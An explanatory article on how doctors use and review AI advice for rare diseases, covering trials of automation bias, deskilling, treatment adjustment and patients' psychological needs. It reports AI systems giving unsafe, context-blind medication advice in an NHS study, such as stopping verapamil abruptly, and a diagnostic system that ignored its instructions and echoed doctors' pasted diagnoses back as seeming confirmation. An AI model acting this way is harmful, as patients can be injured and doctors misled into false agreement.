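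Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 (roughly, the range of true differences that fits the data). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

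The effect of reading a wrong answer was probably larger than 14 points, because only half of the cases in the second group contained errors. If the sound advice on the other half worked as well as it did in the first group, the loss on the three flawed cases averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who did consult it lost an average of about 40 points on the flawed cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

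Doctors in the trial were vulnerable even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

For rare diseases, the first suggestions of DeepRare and liteOdyssey are wrong in about half of all cases or more, which would be unusual for common illnesses. But both systems list five candidates, so a doctor knows that most of them must be wrong. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, because many of DeepRare's errors came from misjudging how much a finding matters.

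### Automation bias or plain misinformation

The Lahore result doesn't prove that doctors trust machines too much, because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who received the same errors in a letter from a colleague would probably have scored lower too. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups were to receive advice from ChatGPT-4o. The trial had no group that worked without AI or received the same errors from a person.

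Researchers could test for automation bias by giving two groups of doctors the same flawed advice, telling one group that it came from ChatGPT and the other that an experienced colleague had written it. If the ChatGPT group did worse, that would be evidence of automation bias. If both groups did equally badly, the problem would be wrong advice from any source. Warnings about AI would then do little, and doctors would need a way to test any second opinion.

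The Lahore trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by the errors with the help that the other group received. A third group with no advice would show how much of the difference is harm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included doctors who used only conventional resources, but that trial planted no errors. Those doctors had a median score of 74%, according to Everett and colleagues, and the Lahore registration describes a very similar scoring scheme. The Lahore physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Perhaps the sound advice on three cases helped them about as much as the errors on the other three hurt them, so they scored about what they would have without AI. This is only a guess, because the two trials recruited different doctors in different countries.

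*Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a trade report on an article by Rodman and Zwaan in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, also argues that evaluators should ask whether a doctor and an AI together reason better than the doctor alone. It argues that a biased model isn't necessarily defective. By that comparison, a tool that sometimes misleads doctors could still be worth using if it helps them more often.

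### A rare kidney cancer

Researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul tested doctors on a real rare disease, using an AI that made its own mistakes. The disease, fumarate hydratase-deficient renal cell carcinoma, accounts for less than 0.4% of kidney cancers. It progresses quickly and looks like other kidney cancers under the microscope. The World Health Organization first listed it in 2016, so most pathologists did not learn about it in training. 정 (2026) reports in *AI의 희귀 질환 진단…최상의 판단 지점은 어디*, an article on the Korean site iNews24, that doctors had suspected the disease from the start in only 36% of the 39 patients studied. If doctors don't suspect it, they may not order the genetic and other tests that confirm it.

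The team trained an image-recognition program on scanned tissue slides. Then 21 doctors, seven of them trainees, read the same 30 difficult cases twice, once alone and once with the program's verdict and a map of the suspicious areas. The two sessions were two weeks apart, and about half of the doctors used the program in the first session. Their median accuracy was 60.0% alone and 73.3% with the program. Across all 630 readings in each condition, the gain was smaller, from 64% to 72%.

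The team then sorted the doctors by how they had responded to the program, classing 14 as accepting and seven as cautious. The program was wrong in five of the 30 cases. The typical accepting doctor gave the same wrong answer in four of those cases, and the typical cautious doctor did so in three. Some of this difference results from the grouping itself, since the team based it on the doctors' responses to the program.

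These rates overstate how often the program misled the doctors, because the five cases were already hard. The 21 doctors got 65% of readings wrong without the program and 71% wrong with it. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the share of correct readings for each type.

| Doctors | Program right (25 cases): alone | Program right: with program | Program wrong (5 cases): alone | Program wrong: with program |
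|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting (14) | 71% | 85% | 31% | 19% |
| Cautious (7) | 67% | 71% | 43% | 49% |

The accepting doctors gained 13.7 points when the program was right and lost 12.9 when it was wrong. The cautious doctors gained 4.0 and 5.7 points, although the second of these gains is only two readings out of 35. If the program is right in a share p of cases, the two types gain equally when

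13.7p − 12.9(1 − p) = 4.0p + 5.7(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.66. The program was right in 83% of the test cases, so accepting its answers helped on average. The cautious approach would do better with a system whose first suggestion is right less than half the time, as with the most difficult undiagnosed patients. The threshold comes from a small study with a yes-or-no question, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. But how readily a doctor should accept an AI's answers depends on how often the AI is right for patients like hers.

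The test cases also differed from ordinary work because half of them were the rare cancer. On the hospital's own test slides, the program wrongly flagged about 15% of the other kidney tumours. If it did the same across all kidney cancers, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. The alarm could still be useful to a pathologist if it only prompts an inexpensive follow-up test, but she shouldn't treat it as a diagnosis.

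Speed may have contributed to the errors. Doctors who had been right without the program took a median of 27 seconds when they gave its wrong answer and 43 seconds when they kept their own right one. The slower readers may have checked more carefully, or they may have already noticed something that didn't fit and needed time to resolve it.

The Asan team concludes that the ability to use AI well is separate from diagnostic skill and experience, and recommends training to suit each doctor's type. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between the doctors' accuracy when working alone and their accuracy with the program was 0.27, but with only 21 doctors, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong. Some doctors also changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. In 36 readings, a doctor who had been right alone was wrong with the program,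 even though the program was right.

### Who should answer first

Three randomised trials tested ways to help doctors use AI advice well. One is the trial by Everett and colleagues. Another, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026), is the Lahore team's second trial. The third is *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026). All three used written cases instead of patients. The effects below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

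| Trial | Doctors | Model | What the researchers varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | Customised GPT-4 | Whether the doctor answered before or after seeing the AI's answer | AI first scored 3.0 higher (−1.7 to 7.6) |
| Qazi and colleagues | 72 | ChatGPT-5.1 | Ratings of how reliable the advice was | Ratings raised the score by 7.6 (1.4 to 13.9) |
| Liu and Wu | 96 | GPT-5.2 | What doctors were told about responsibility | Reminders at disagreements raised accuracy by 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

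Everett and colleagues found no clear benefit from the usual advice that doctors record their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, compared with 82% for those who answered first and then revised. Those who saw the AI's answer first also scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would most affect a patient.

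This can be reconciled with the skin study because the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial was usually right, scoring about 87% by itself, so doctors who relied on it mostly gained. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps doctors catch them. In the skin study, seeing the AI's answer first made physicians defer to it more, which would help when the answer is right and hurt when it is wrong. For rare diseases, where the first suggestion is often wrong, it is probably still safer for doctors to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

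Doctors scored higher with either order than with conventional resources alone, where they averaged 75%. But that 75% came from the first answers of the same doctors who later revised them with the AI's help, so some of their improvement to 82% could have come from looking at the case again. After seeing the AI's answer, they improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

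The trial also showed that the doctor can influence the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the system together with the case. The system had instructions to disregard them but didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI had answered first. A doctor who tells the system what she suspects may get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation. She can avoid this by writing her diagnosis somewhere else and giving the system only the findings.

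### Warnings and reminders

Qazi and colleagues tested a way to make doctors more careful when the advice is doubtful. As in their first trial, AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases, and the advice on three contained planted errors. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

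The 7.6-point gain is about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The trial that found the gain combined the general accuracy figure with the case-by-case ratings, so it can't show which of them helped.

The traffic light protects doctors from one model's errors by relying on three others, so it works only if those models don't make the same mistakes. The other models would often detect an error that a researcher has written into the advice, but they may miss one that language models tend to share, such as giving too much weight to a common antibody. A green light would then make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer. The trial would be more convincing if the researchers repeated it with errors that ChatGPT had made itself.

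Liu and Wu tested whether doctors judge better when told they are responsible for the outcome. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they gave licensed physicians in China ten cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. For each case, the physician made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's answer and reasoning, and could revise the diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

The control group diagnosed 59.2% of cases correctly. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility did about as well, at 59.6%. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, a drop that could be due to chance, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Those reminded of their responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's got 71.7% right. Making a doctor responsible for the AI's output may therefore do little to improve her review of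 it, but reminding her of that responsibility when she and the AI disagree may help.

This result should be replicated before hospitals rely on it. Each group had only 24 physicians, and they knew which arrangement applied to them. Physicians in both the shared-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, but only the reminder group became more accurate. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, so they can't explain why. They specified their analysis in advance but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor allowed this because the risk of bias appeared low.

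Reminders of this kind also don't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. In Liu and Wu's procedure, a physician who agreed with GPT-5.2 went straight to the next case. In the Asan study, the doctor's unaided verdict matched the program's in 435 readings, and 16% of those shared verdicts were wrong.

### Losing the skill to review

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become less able to check it. AHRQ calls this deskilling and gives the example of a radiologist who loses confidence or proficiency in reading scans without an algorithm. It also mentions the generation effect. People remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so a clinician who has an AI program write her notes may recall less about the patient. AHRQ describes deskilling as a concern but doesn't estimate how common it is or how large the effect is.

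The simplest way to look for deskilling is to compare doctors' unaided results before and after their hospital introduces AI. But the hospital may also have become busier or received different patients. Doctors might use the AI only for some kinds of patient, which would change the mix of cases they handle unaided. Any of these changes could worsen their results without any loss of skill. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test everyone on the same cases without it. The trials of planted errors, answer order and reminders were far too short to detect deskilling, because each doctor took part for a single session.

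Deskilling matters even when a doctor has never seen the rare disease in question, because the search for it depends on general skills that can be lost, such as taking a history and noticing small feet or deposits in the tendons. Doctors also need to judge which findings matter most, and a doctor who had stopped practising this would be unlikely to notice when an AI weighs them wrongly.

Trainees might never acquire the skill. In the Asan study, the seven trainees' median accuracy was 56.7% alone and 63.3% with the program, a difference that could be due to chance. The seven specialists in urological and genital tumours improved from 60.0% to 76.7%. The groups are very small, but the result is consistent with the idea that doctors need to know something about a disease to benefit from an AI's advice on it.

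### A routine for reviewing the AI's suggestion

A full review takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors spent 10 to 12 minutes on each written case, without having to question or examine a patient. The routine below is therefore better suited to patients whose doctor already suspects a rare disease than to every appointment. Some of its steps have stronger evidence than others, and no trial has tested them together.

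1. Before opening the system, the doctor writes down her likeliest diagnoses, the main evidence for and against each, and how confident she is. The skin study supports forming a view first, because it reduced deference. Everett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from this order with an AI that was usually right.

2. She starts a new conversation and enters the patient's findings without her own diagnosis. Everett and colleagues' comparison of the doctors' and the AI's lists supports this, but it covered only 58 cases and they hadn't planned it in advance.

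3. If the AI's answer differs from hers, she stops and decides which findings should settle the question. Liu and Wu's trial supports a prompt at this point. Writing down the reason for accepting or rejecting the answer rests on reasoning alone, but it would let a colleague review the decision later.

4. If the answers agree, she still looks for typical findings of the disease that the patient lacks and considers at least one alternative. This step rests on reasoning alone. The Asan figures show only that agreement can be wrong, and not that a further check would reveal it.

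5. If she is inclined to accept a diagnosis she doesn't know well, she can have a model from a different developer assess it. The nudge trial supports this for planted errors. A warning is a good reason to look again, but the absence of one is weak reassurance.

6. She checks the references that the diagnosis depends on, then returns to the patient to ask about or examine the findings that would distinguish the remaining candidates. This also rests on reasoning alone, because doctors in the trials had only written cases or slides. In a clinic, the patient can provide information that the AI never had, and a doctor who uses it has a much stronger basis for disagreeing.

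7. She regularly diagnoses some cases without AI and compares her answers with the confirmed diagnoses. This rests on reasoning alone too, and nobody knows how much practice would be enough. Cases that the hospital has already solved would be suitable, since practising on them delays nobody's diagnosis.

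## Fitting the treatment to the patient's physical condition

After a doctor has reviewed and accepted a diagnosis, she still has to decide how to treat it. Globes, an Israeli newspaper, describes a 77-year-old insurance agent who came to the Mayo Clinic short of breath. An AI analysis of his heart tracing gave a 98% probability of cardiac amyloidosis, a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, and imaging confirmed it. He had never taken regular medication, and he now takes seven to ten drugs a day. Someone had to choose each drug, set its dose and check it against the others, and the diagnosis alone was not enough to make those decisions.

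### Why patients with the same disease need different treatments

The kidneys and liver clear most drugs, so a standard dose can build up to a toxic level when either organ works poorly. Small children and frail old people also process drugs differently. A very old patient may not live long enough to benefit from a drug that prevents complications ten years later. Pregnancy rules out some drugs. For example, valproate controls many kinds of epilepsy but can cause malformations in the fetus. Treating one disease can also worsen another, as when steroids that calm an overactive immune system make diabetes much worse.

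Genes can change how the body handles a drug. People who inherit two inactive copies of the gene TPMT can't break down azathioprine normally, and a standard dose can shut down their bone marrow. The gene that causes a disease can also determine which drugs help. Carbamazepine, a common epilepsy drug that blocks sodium channels in nerve cells, often makes seizures worse in people with Dravet syndrome.

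Finally, the local service has to be able to deliver the treatment. A drug that requires weekly blood tests is unsafe for a patient who lives hours from a laboratory, even if it would otherwise be the best choice.

### When the evidence is a handful of patients

Cassauwers (2026) reports in *AI joins the quest to find new treatments for rare diseases* that only about 5 to 6% of rare diseases have an approved therapy. The share of patients with an approved therapy is probably higher, because companies have more reason to develop drugs for the more common rare diseases. For patients without one, doctors treat the symptoms, look for a clinical trial or prescribe off-label, which means using a drug for a purpose that no regulator has approved.

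Idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease shows how thin the evidence for a treatment can be. In this disease, the immune system releases too many inflammatory signals, the lymph nodes swell and organs can fail. The drug tocilizumab helps some patients. In *A Placebo-Controlled Exploratory Trial of Sirolimus for Tocilizumab-Resistant Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease*, Koga, Sumiyoshi and colleagues (2025) tested sirolimus against placebo for patients whom tocilizumab doesn't help. They stopped the trial early and reported descriptive results from two patients.

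Case reports can also conflict. *Multicentric Castleman Disease*, itself a case report, cites two patients with both Castleman disease and Sjögren syndrome (another immune disease) who were treated with rituximab. One went into remission, but the other, who had several further complications, responded poorly. A search that found only the successful case would be misleading. In an older series of eight patients that the report describes, one recovered with no specific treatment, so a recovery after taking a drug doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

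Even a proven drug may be untested in the patient's situation. Tocilizumab is an approved treatment for idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, but when a 48-year-old patient with the disease needed a lung transplant, nobody knew how well or how safely the drug worked in transplant patients. *Lung transplantation for idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease* (Tomioka, Otani et al., 2021) reports that the treatment succeeded in this patient.

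Doctors are also more likely to write up a success than a failure. Suppose 50 doctors each try a drug on one patient, and it helps ten of the patients. If the doctors publish half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, the literature will contain five successes and two failures. A system that reads every published paper would find a success rate of 71% for a drug that works in 20% of patients. Reading more papers can't correct this, because the other 43 cases were never published.

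### An invented case: the first-choice drug is wrong

A man of 50 has had attacks of fever and abdominal pain since childhood. Abnormal protein deposits destroyed his kidneys, and he received a transplant ten years ago. An AI system now suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease that can cause such deposits, and a genetic test supports the diagnosis. Colchicine is the first-choice drug in the literature, supported by decades of use and randomised trials. The man also takes ciclosporin to stop his body from rejecting the kidney.

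The table follows his treatment from the goal to the rule for stopping.

| Step | What an AI system could supply | What someone still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the goal | The usual aims: fewer attacks and protection of the kidney | How often he has attacks, and how much protein is in his urine |
| List the options | Colchicine and the drugs that block interleukin-1, an inflammatory signal, with the trials and case reports for each | Which of them the hospital can obtain and pay for |
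| Check them against the patient | Dose limits and known interactions | His kidney function today, what he really takes, and any hidden infection |
| Start | A dose and a list of tests to do beforehand | How he reacts to the first dose |
| Monitor | Reminders, and a chart of attacks and blood results | The attacks and the blood results themselves |
| Stop | An alert when a result crosses an agreed limit | Whether the drug or something else caused the change |

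The third step rules out colchicine. Doctors often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The patient weighs 64 kg. His record contains a creatinine (a waste product in the blood) of 1.6 mg/dL from eight months ago, which gives a clearance of 50 mL/min. A new test shows 2.8 mg/dL, which gives 29 mL/min. The formula assumes that creatinine is stable, so the doctor needs to repeat the test. The formula also overestimates kidney function in people who have lost a lot of muscle, and she can see whether he has when she examines him.

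Ciclosporin blocks a protein that pumps colchicine out of cells. Either ciclosporin or poor kidney function alone would call for a lower dose of colchicine. But the US prescribing information rules colchicine out for patients who have kidney impairment and also take a drug like ciclosporin, because ordinary doses have killed such patients. A program that checked the two problems separately could recommend a lower dose both times, when the patient should not take colchicine at all.

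Stopping ciclosporin would remove the interaction but could make him lose the kidney. The transplant team has to find out why his creatinine has risen and decide whether a different drug could protect the kidney. If he stays on ciclosporin, the doctor might choose canakinumab, an antibody that blocks interleukin-1. The kidneys don't have to clear it, and a randomised trial supports its use in patients whom colchicine hasn't helped. But it weakens the body's defences, as ciclosporin already does, so she first tests him for tuberculosis. Little has been published on its use in transplant patients.

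Before the first injection, she writes down what would count as success, such as half as many attacks and normal inflammation markers after 16 weeks. She also writes that she will stop the drug if he gets a serious infection or hasn't benefited by then. Because the disease comes and goes, without such a rule she could easily continue a useless drug, mistaking a good month for a response and thinking that a bad month might have been worse without it.

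### Testing AI advice for harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how often AI advice of this kind could hurt a patient. Its 100 cases, across ten specialties, came from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, for the harm of wrongly taking or omitting them.

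The study's 2026 revision focused on 20 language models and four medical search tools, which base their answers on retrieved papers and guidelines. The best system's advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst system's in 24.6%. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system. The medical search tools had the lowest error rates.

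In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue treatment with the cancer drug nivolumab after reacting badly to an infusion, with unstable blood pressure and blue skin. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives and advised a slower infusion with protective drugs, but warned that the next reaction might be worse.

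More than 80% of the severe errors, though, were omissions, such as not mentioning a necessary test. Omissions are hard to catch because a doctor reviewing a plan can question a listed drug but may not notice that a test is missing.

The grading may exaggerate the number of omissions. A program compared each answer with the list of actions, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. But the severe omissions are harder to dismiss, because an omission counted as severe only if all three specialists who rated it agreed.

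NOHARM also doesn't test the skill that matters most for fitting a treatment to a patient, which is changing the advice when a relevant detail changes, such as a creatinine of 2.8 instead of 0.9. Researchers could test this by altering one such value at a time. For each case in NOHARM, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, and every model did worse on the altered versions, which shows that irrelevant details distract the models. The team also added missing information to the cases, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would notice that a result was absent or out of date.

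### Doctors who leave out good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in April 2026 with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better with access to AI but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The physicians exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 per case and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

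If the doctors had adopted every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's answers. However, the scoring rewards complete plans, and acting on every suggestion might mean ordering more tests than a real patient would tolerate. Still, the result suggests a different failure of oversight from automation bias, because these doctors rejected or overlooked advice that would have helped.

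A second AI system can find some of the missing items. On average, models improved 2.6 percentage points more when they reviewed the work of another company's model than when they reviewed their own. Some combinations did no better than a single model, because the gain depended on a strong model doing the final review.

### Advice that ignores the patient's record

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong when a model works from real records. The study tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to find medication problems and propose what to do about them, and an experienced clinician judged its answers.

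The model raised an alarm for all 206 patients who had a problem and for 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it both identified every problem and proposed a fully correct response for only 71 of the 206 (34%). Its true performance is probably worse, because the clinician saw its answers before making a judgment. Normand and colleagues estimate that this anchoring raised the clinician's agreement with the model on whether a patient had a problem by at least 8 percentage points.

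Only 25 of the model's 178 failures (14%) were factual errors, such as the claim that a brand of heart drug contained an opioid. In the other 153, the model misjudged the patient's situation or how care works in practice. One 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty had stopped four of her heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. This might have been right for a younger patient, but the clinician considered it inappropriate for her.

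Other recommendations had a sensible aim but were unsafe to follow. The model flagged that a patient was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a risky combination, and recommended withholding the methotrexate. Stopping the drug could have caused a relapse of a serious disease, and the right step was to ask the specialist. The model also recommended that a 76-year-old woman stop amitriptyline at once, although the dose should be reduced gradually.

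The clinician judged that 48.3% of these errors would have caused no harm and 43.5% mild harm if someone had followed the advice without review. One was potentially severe because the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately, without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. The model also did worse with more complex patients. It scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 for patients on at most four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, a group that includes many people with rare diseases.

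The records contained no free-text notes, so the model couldn't read why someone had stopped a drug or what the patient and family had agreed. It also had no drug reference. Newer models with full notes and a drug database would probably do better, but the study can't show by how much.

A system can help even if its advice is imperfect. Normand and colleagues summarise a trial by Korom and colleagues that tested a safety tool based on GPT-4o and covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without, and the researchers detected no harm from its advice. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the trial did not clearly show that fewer errors led to better health.

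Patients who ask a chatbot directly have no clinician to check the answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) compared public chatbots' answers to such questions. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), 5% to 13% of the answers to 222 questions were unsafe, depending on the model. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both now superseded.

### Finding a new use for an old drug

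When a disease has no good treatment, AI can search existing drugs for candidates. Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) describes a man with Castleman disease who was about to enter hospice care after several treatments had failed. A machine-learning system ranked about 4,000 existing drugs by how likely they were to work against his disease. Adalimumab, an arthritis drug that blocks the inflammatory signal TNF, ranked first.

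The ranking connected known facts. David Fajgenbaum, who led the study and has Castleman disease, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that researchers knew which genes the disease involved and which genes a TNF blocker affected, but hadn't noticed the overlap.

People did the remaining work. In the laboratory, the team found that TNF signalling was stronger in the most severely ill patients and that patients' immune cells produced more TNF than those of healthy people. Fajgenbaum and Luke Chen, the man's doctor in Vancouver, then decided to try the drug. Almost two years later, the patient was still in remission.

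The decision depended on the man's condition as much as on the ranking. Adalimumab raises the risk of serious infection, a reasonable risk for someone with no other options. The same ranking would have been a poor reason to switch a patient whose disease was controlled by tocilizumab. The man's recovery is a single case, and the disease sometimes improves by itself. To judge the system, researchers would need to report how many of its top-ranked drugs failed when doctors tried them.

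Fajgenbaum estimates that a few hundred Americans a year have a flare-up as deadly as this man's. That may be enough for a small trial, but Koga and colleagues' experience suggests that recruiting patients would be hard.

### A drug designed for one child

Some treatments are designed for a single patient. A child with a harmful variant in SCN2A, a gene for a sodium channel in nerve cells, can have constant seizures and severe developmental delay. SciTechDaily's *Teen Walks Independently After Treatment Targets the Genetic Root of Epilepsy* describes a 14-year-old for whom researchers in San Diego designed an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand of DNA that reduces the output of a chosen gene. Everyone has two copies of SCN2A, and the healthy one has to keep working, so the researchers aimed the drug at a harmless stretch of DNA that lay beside the mutation and distinguished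 the faulty copy.

Doctors injected the drug into the patient's spinal fluid under anaesthesia every two to three months. Over two years, seizures fell by 90%, and the patient walked independently for the first time at 15. A nine-year-old who received a different individually designed drug had only 26% fewer seizures. According to the published accounts, researchers and doctors did the work, and AI seems to have had no major part in it. AI could perhaps help choose the DNA sequence, but nobody could have predicted either result from the children's genomes.

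Follow-up also changed the treatment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ثورة في الطب الدقيق* reports that the older patient's walking began to decline before the next dose was due. The team obtained approval for a new schedule, and the patient walked independently again. This decline and recovery is better evidence of the drug's effect than the overall improvement. A child may develop new skills for other reasons, but a skill that fades as a drug wears off and returns with the next dose probably depends on the drug.

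Doctors have to decide whether to begin such a treatment before they know any of this. Aartsma-Rus, de Gusmao and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized antisense oligonucleotide treatment eligibility of patients living with neurodevelopmental diseases*, ask whether the disorder is still treatable, when treatment would have to start, and whether the likely benefit justifies the burden and risk. The burden includes repeated anaesthesia, which is hard on a child who gains little from the treatment.

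Few hospitals can offer such drugs, and regulators are still working out how to approve them. BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* reports that the company EveryONE Medicines closed in March 2026, reportedly because a new US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pathway still required a separate application for every drug. In October, the FDA proposed a framework for therapies that treat different subsets of patients with the same disease, according to *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026).

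### Which adjustments need a doctor

The failures in the NHS study give a rough idea of how much of this work a system could take over. The 25 factual errors and the 30 that came from misunderstanding British practice make up 31% of the total. In one of these, the model mistook two ramipril tablets of different strengths for an accidental duplicate, although no single tablet provides the intended dose. A drug database and a set of local prescribing rules could prevent many such errors without a doctor's involvement.

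Another 74 failures (42%) involved overconfidence or unsafe steps, and in most of these the model acted before it had the necessary information. A system could be trained to require a blood test or a current list of medicines before it recommends anything. Someone would still have to draw the blood and ask the patient about their medicines, but a nurse or pharmacist could do both.

In the remaining 49 errors (28%), the model applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. It is less clear that more data would prevent these errors. The 80-year-old woman's frailty was in her record, and the model still recommended four drugs. But her record didn't include what she wanted from treatment, and a clinician without that information might have hesitated too. Researchers could partly answer this question by giving a current model the same patients' full notes and counting how many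 of the 49 errors remain.

There is little reason to involve a doctor in calculations that follow agreed rules. A program can work out a dose from kidney function or detect that colchicine and ciclosporin shouldn't be combined, as reliably at the end of a long shift as at the start. It could also adjust a dose within fixed limits if a blood test would quickly reveal a mistake and the next dose could correct it.

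The argument for involving a doctor is much stronger when the evidence is a few case reports, or when a mistake would be permanent. Both are true in the invented case. No agreed rule covers the choice between protecting the transplanted kidney and using the best drug for the fever, and the loss of the kidney would be permanent. A system could set out the options and their risks, but the transplant team would still need to examine the patient, find out why his kidney function is falling and follow him closely after any change in treatment.

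## Meeting the patient's psychological needs and preferences

A patient may not want a treatment even if it suits their kidneys, genes and other drugs. Someone has to find that out by talking with the patient, who may have spent years trying to convince doctors that something is wrong.

### Years without a diagnosis

For *Lived Experiences of Patients With Rare Diseases and Healthcare System Barriers*, Soriano-Martin, Ruiz-González and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 patients in Spain. One woman with a mitochondrial disease, which disrupts cells' energy supply, had waited 14 years for her diagnosis. Doctors kept telling her everything was normal, and she eventually stopped seeing them out of shame and "feeling like a liar". A man who had waited 28 years said that other people eventually make you believe your situation is normal.

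Doctors often disbelieve patients with rare diseases. EURORDIS's *Survey reveals lengthy diagnostic delays* reports that 60% of respondents had received a wrong psychological diagnosis or had their symptoms dismissed. In *It’s not all in my head!*, a medical student with a rare disease describes wanting to be completely honest with doctors but worrying that they would then stop listening. A patient with this worry may hide real depression from a doctor who could treat it.

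Parents often blame themselves for a child's rare disease. For *Participant experiences of genome sequencing for rare diseases*, Peter, Hammond and colleagues (2022) interviewed participants in the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British programme that sequenced the DNA of patients with rare diseases or cancer. One mother had wondered whether her age, her weight or something she overlooked in pregnancy had harmed her child. Another parent, whose overweight son had an increased appetite, had been threatened with losing him and thought a genetic diagnosis would have prevented this.

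EURORDIS's *Improve our mental health!* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 9,897 patients and family members in 45 European countries. The table compares their answers with estimates for the general population.

| Difficulty | Patients and families | EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe depressive symptoms | 44% | 6.1% |
| Clinically significant anxiety | 42% | 5.4% |
| Loneliness | 45% | 2–10% |
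| Suicidal thoughts | 31% (past six months) | 3–6% (past year) |

These gaps are probably overestimates. People chose whether to take part, and those in distress may have been more willing to answer. The depression questionnaire also counts poor sleep, low energy and slow movement, which a disease can cause without depression. About nine in ten respondents already had a diagnosis, so the figures mostly describe living with a diagnosed rare disease rather than waiting for a diagnosis.

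In *Anxiety and quality‐of‐life for parents of children with undiagnosed rare conditions*, Patel, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 374 parents in England who were still waiting for a diagnosis. Their average anxiety score was only 5.3 out of 21, but 22% had moderate or severe anxiety. Parents who said they coped badly with uncertainty tended to be more anxious. Only 27% of the parents who received the survey returned it, and the most exhausted may not have had time. Still, doctors have to ask families how they are coping rather than assume that every family without a diagnosis is in crisis.

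Half of EURORDIS's respondents had no emotional support while seeking a diagnosis, not even from friends or relatives. Their diagnosis took 4.9 years on average, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 years for people who had some support. EURORDIS suggests that support may speed up diagnosis, though a well-run clinic might provide both a psychologist and a faster diagnosis without one causing the other.

### Why relief and grief come together

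*Ending an Odyssey?* (Heath, Hammerl and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 parents of 13 children in Salzburg after genetic tests had confirmed a mitochondrial disease. Before the diagnosis, all the parents had hoped the symptoms would go away. The diagnosis ended that hope, because these diseases usually get worse and often kill before adulthood. But it freed some parents from the suspicion that they had caused the illness, and one mother stopped fearing that her daughter might die at any moment.

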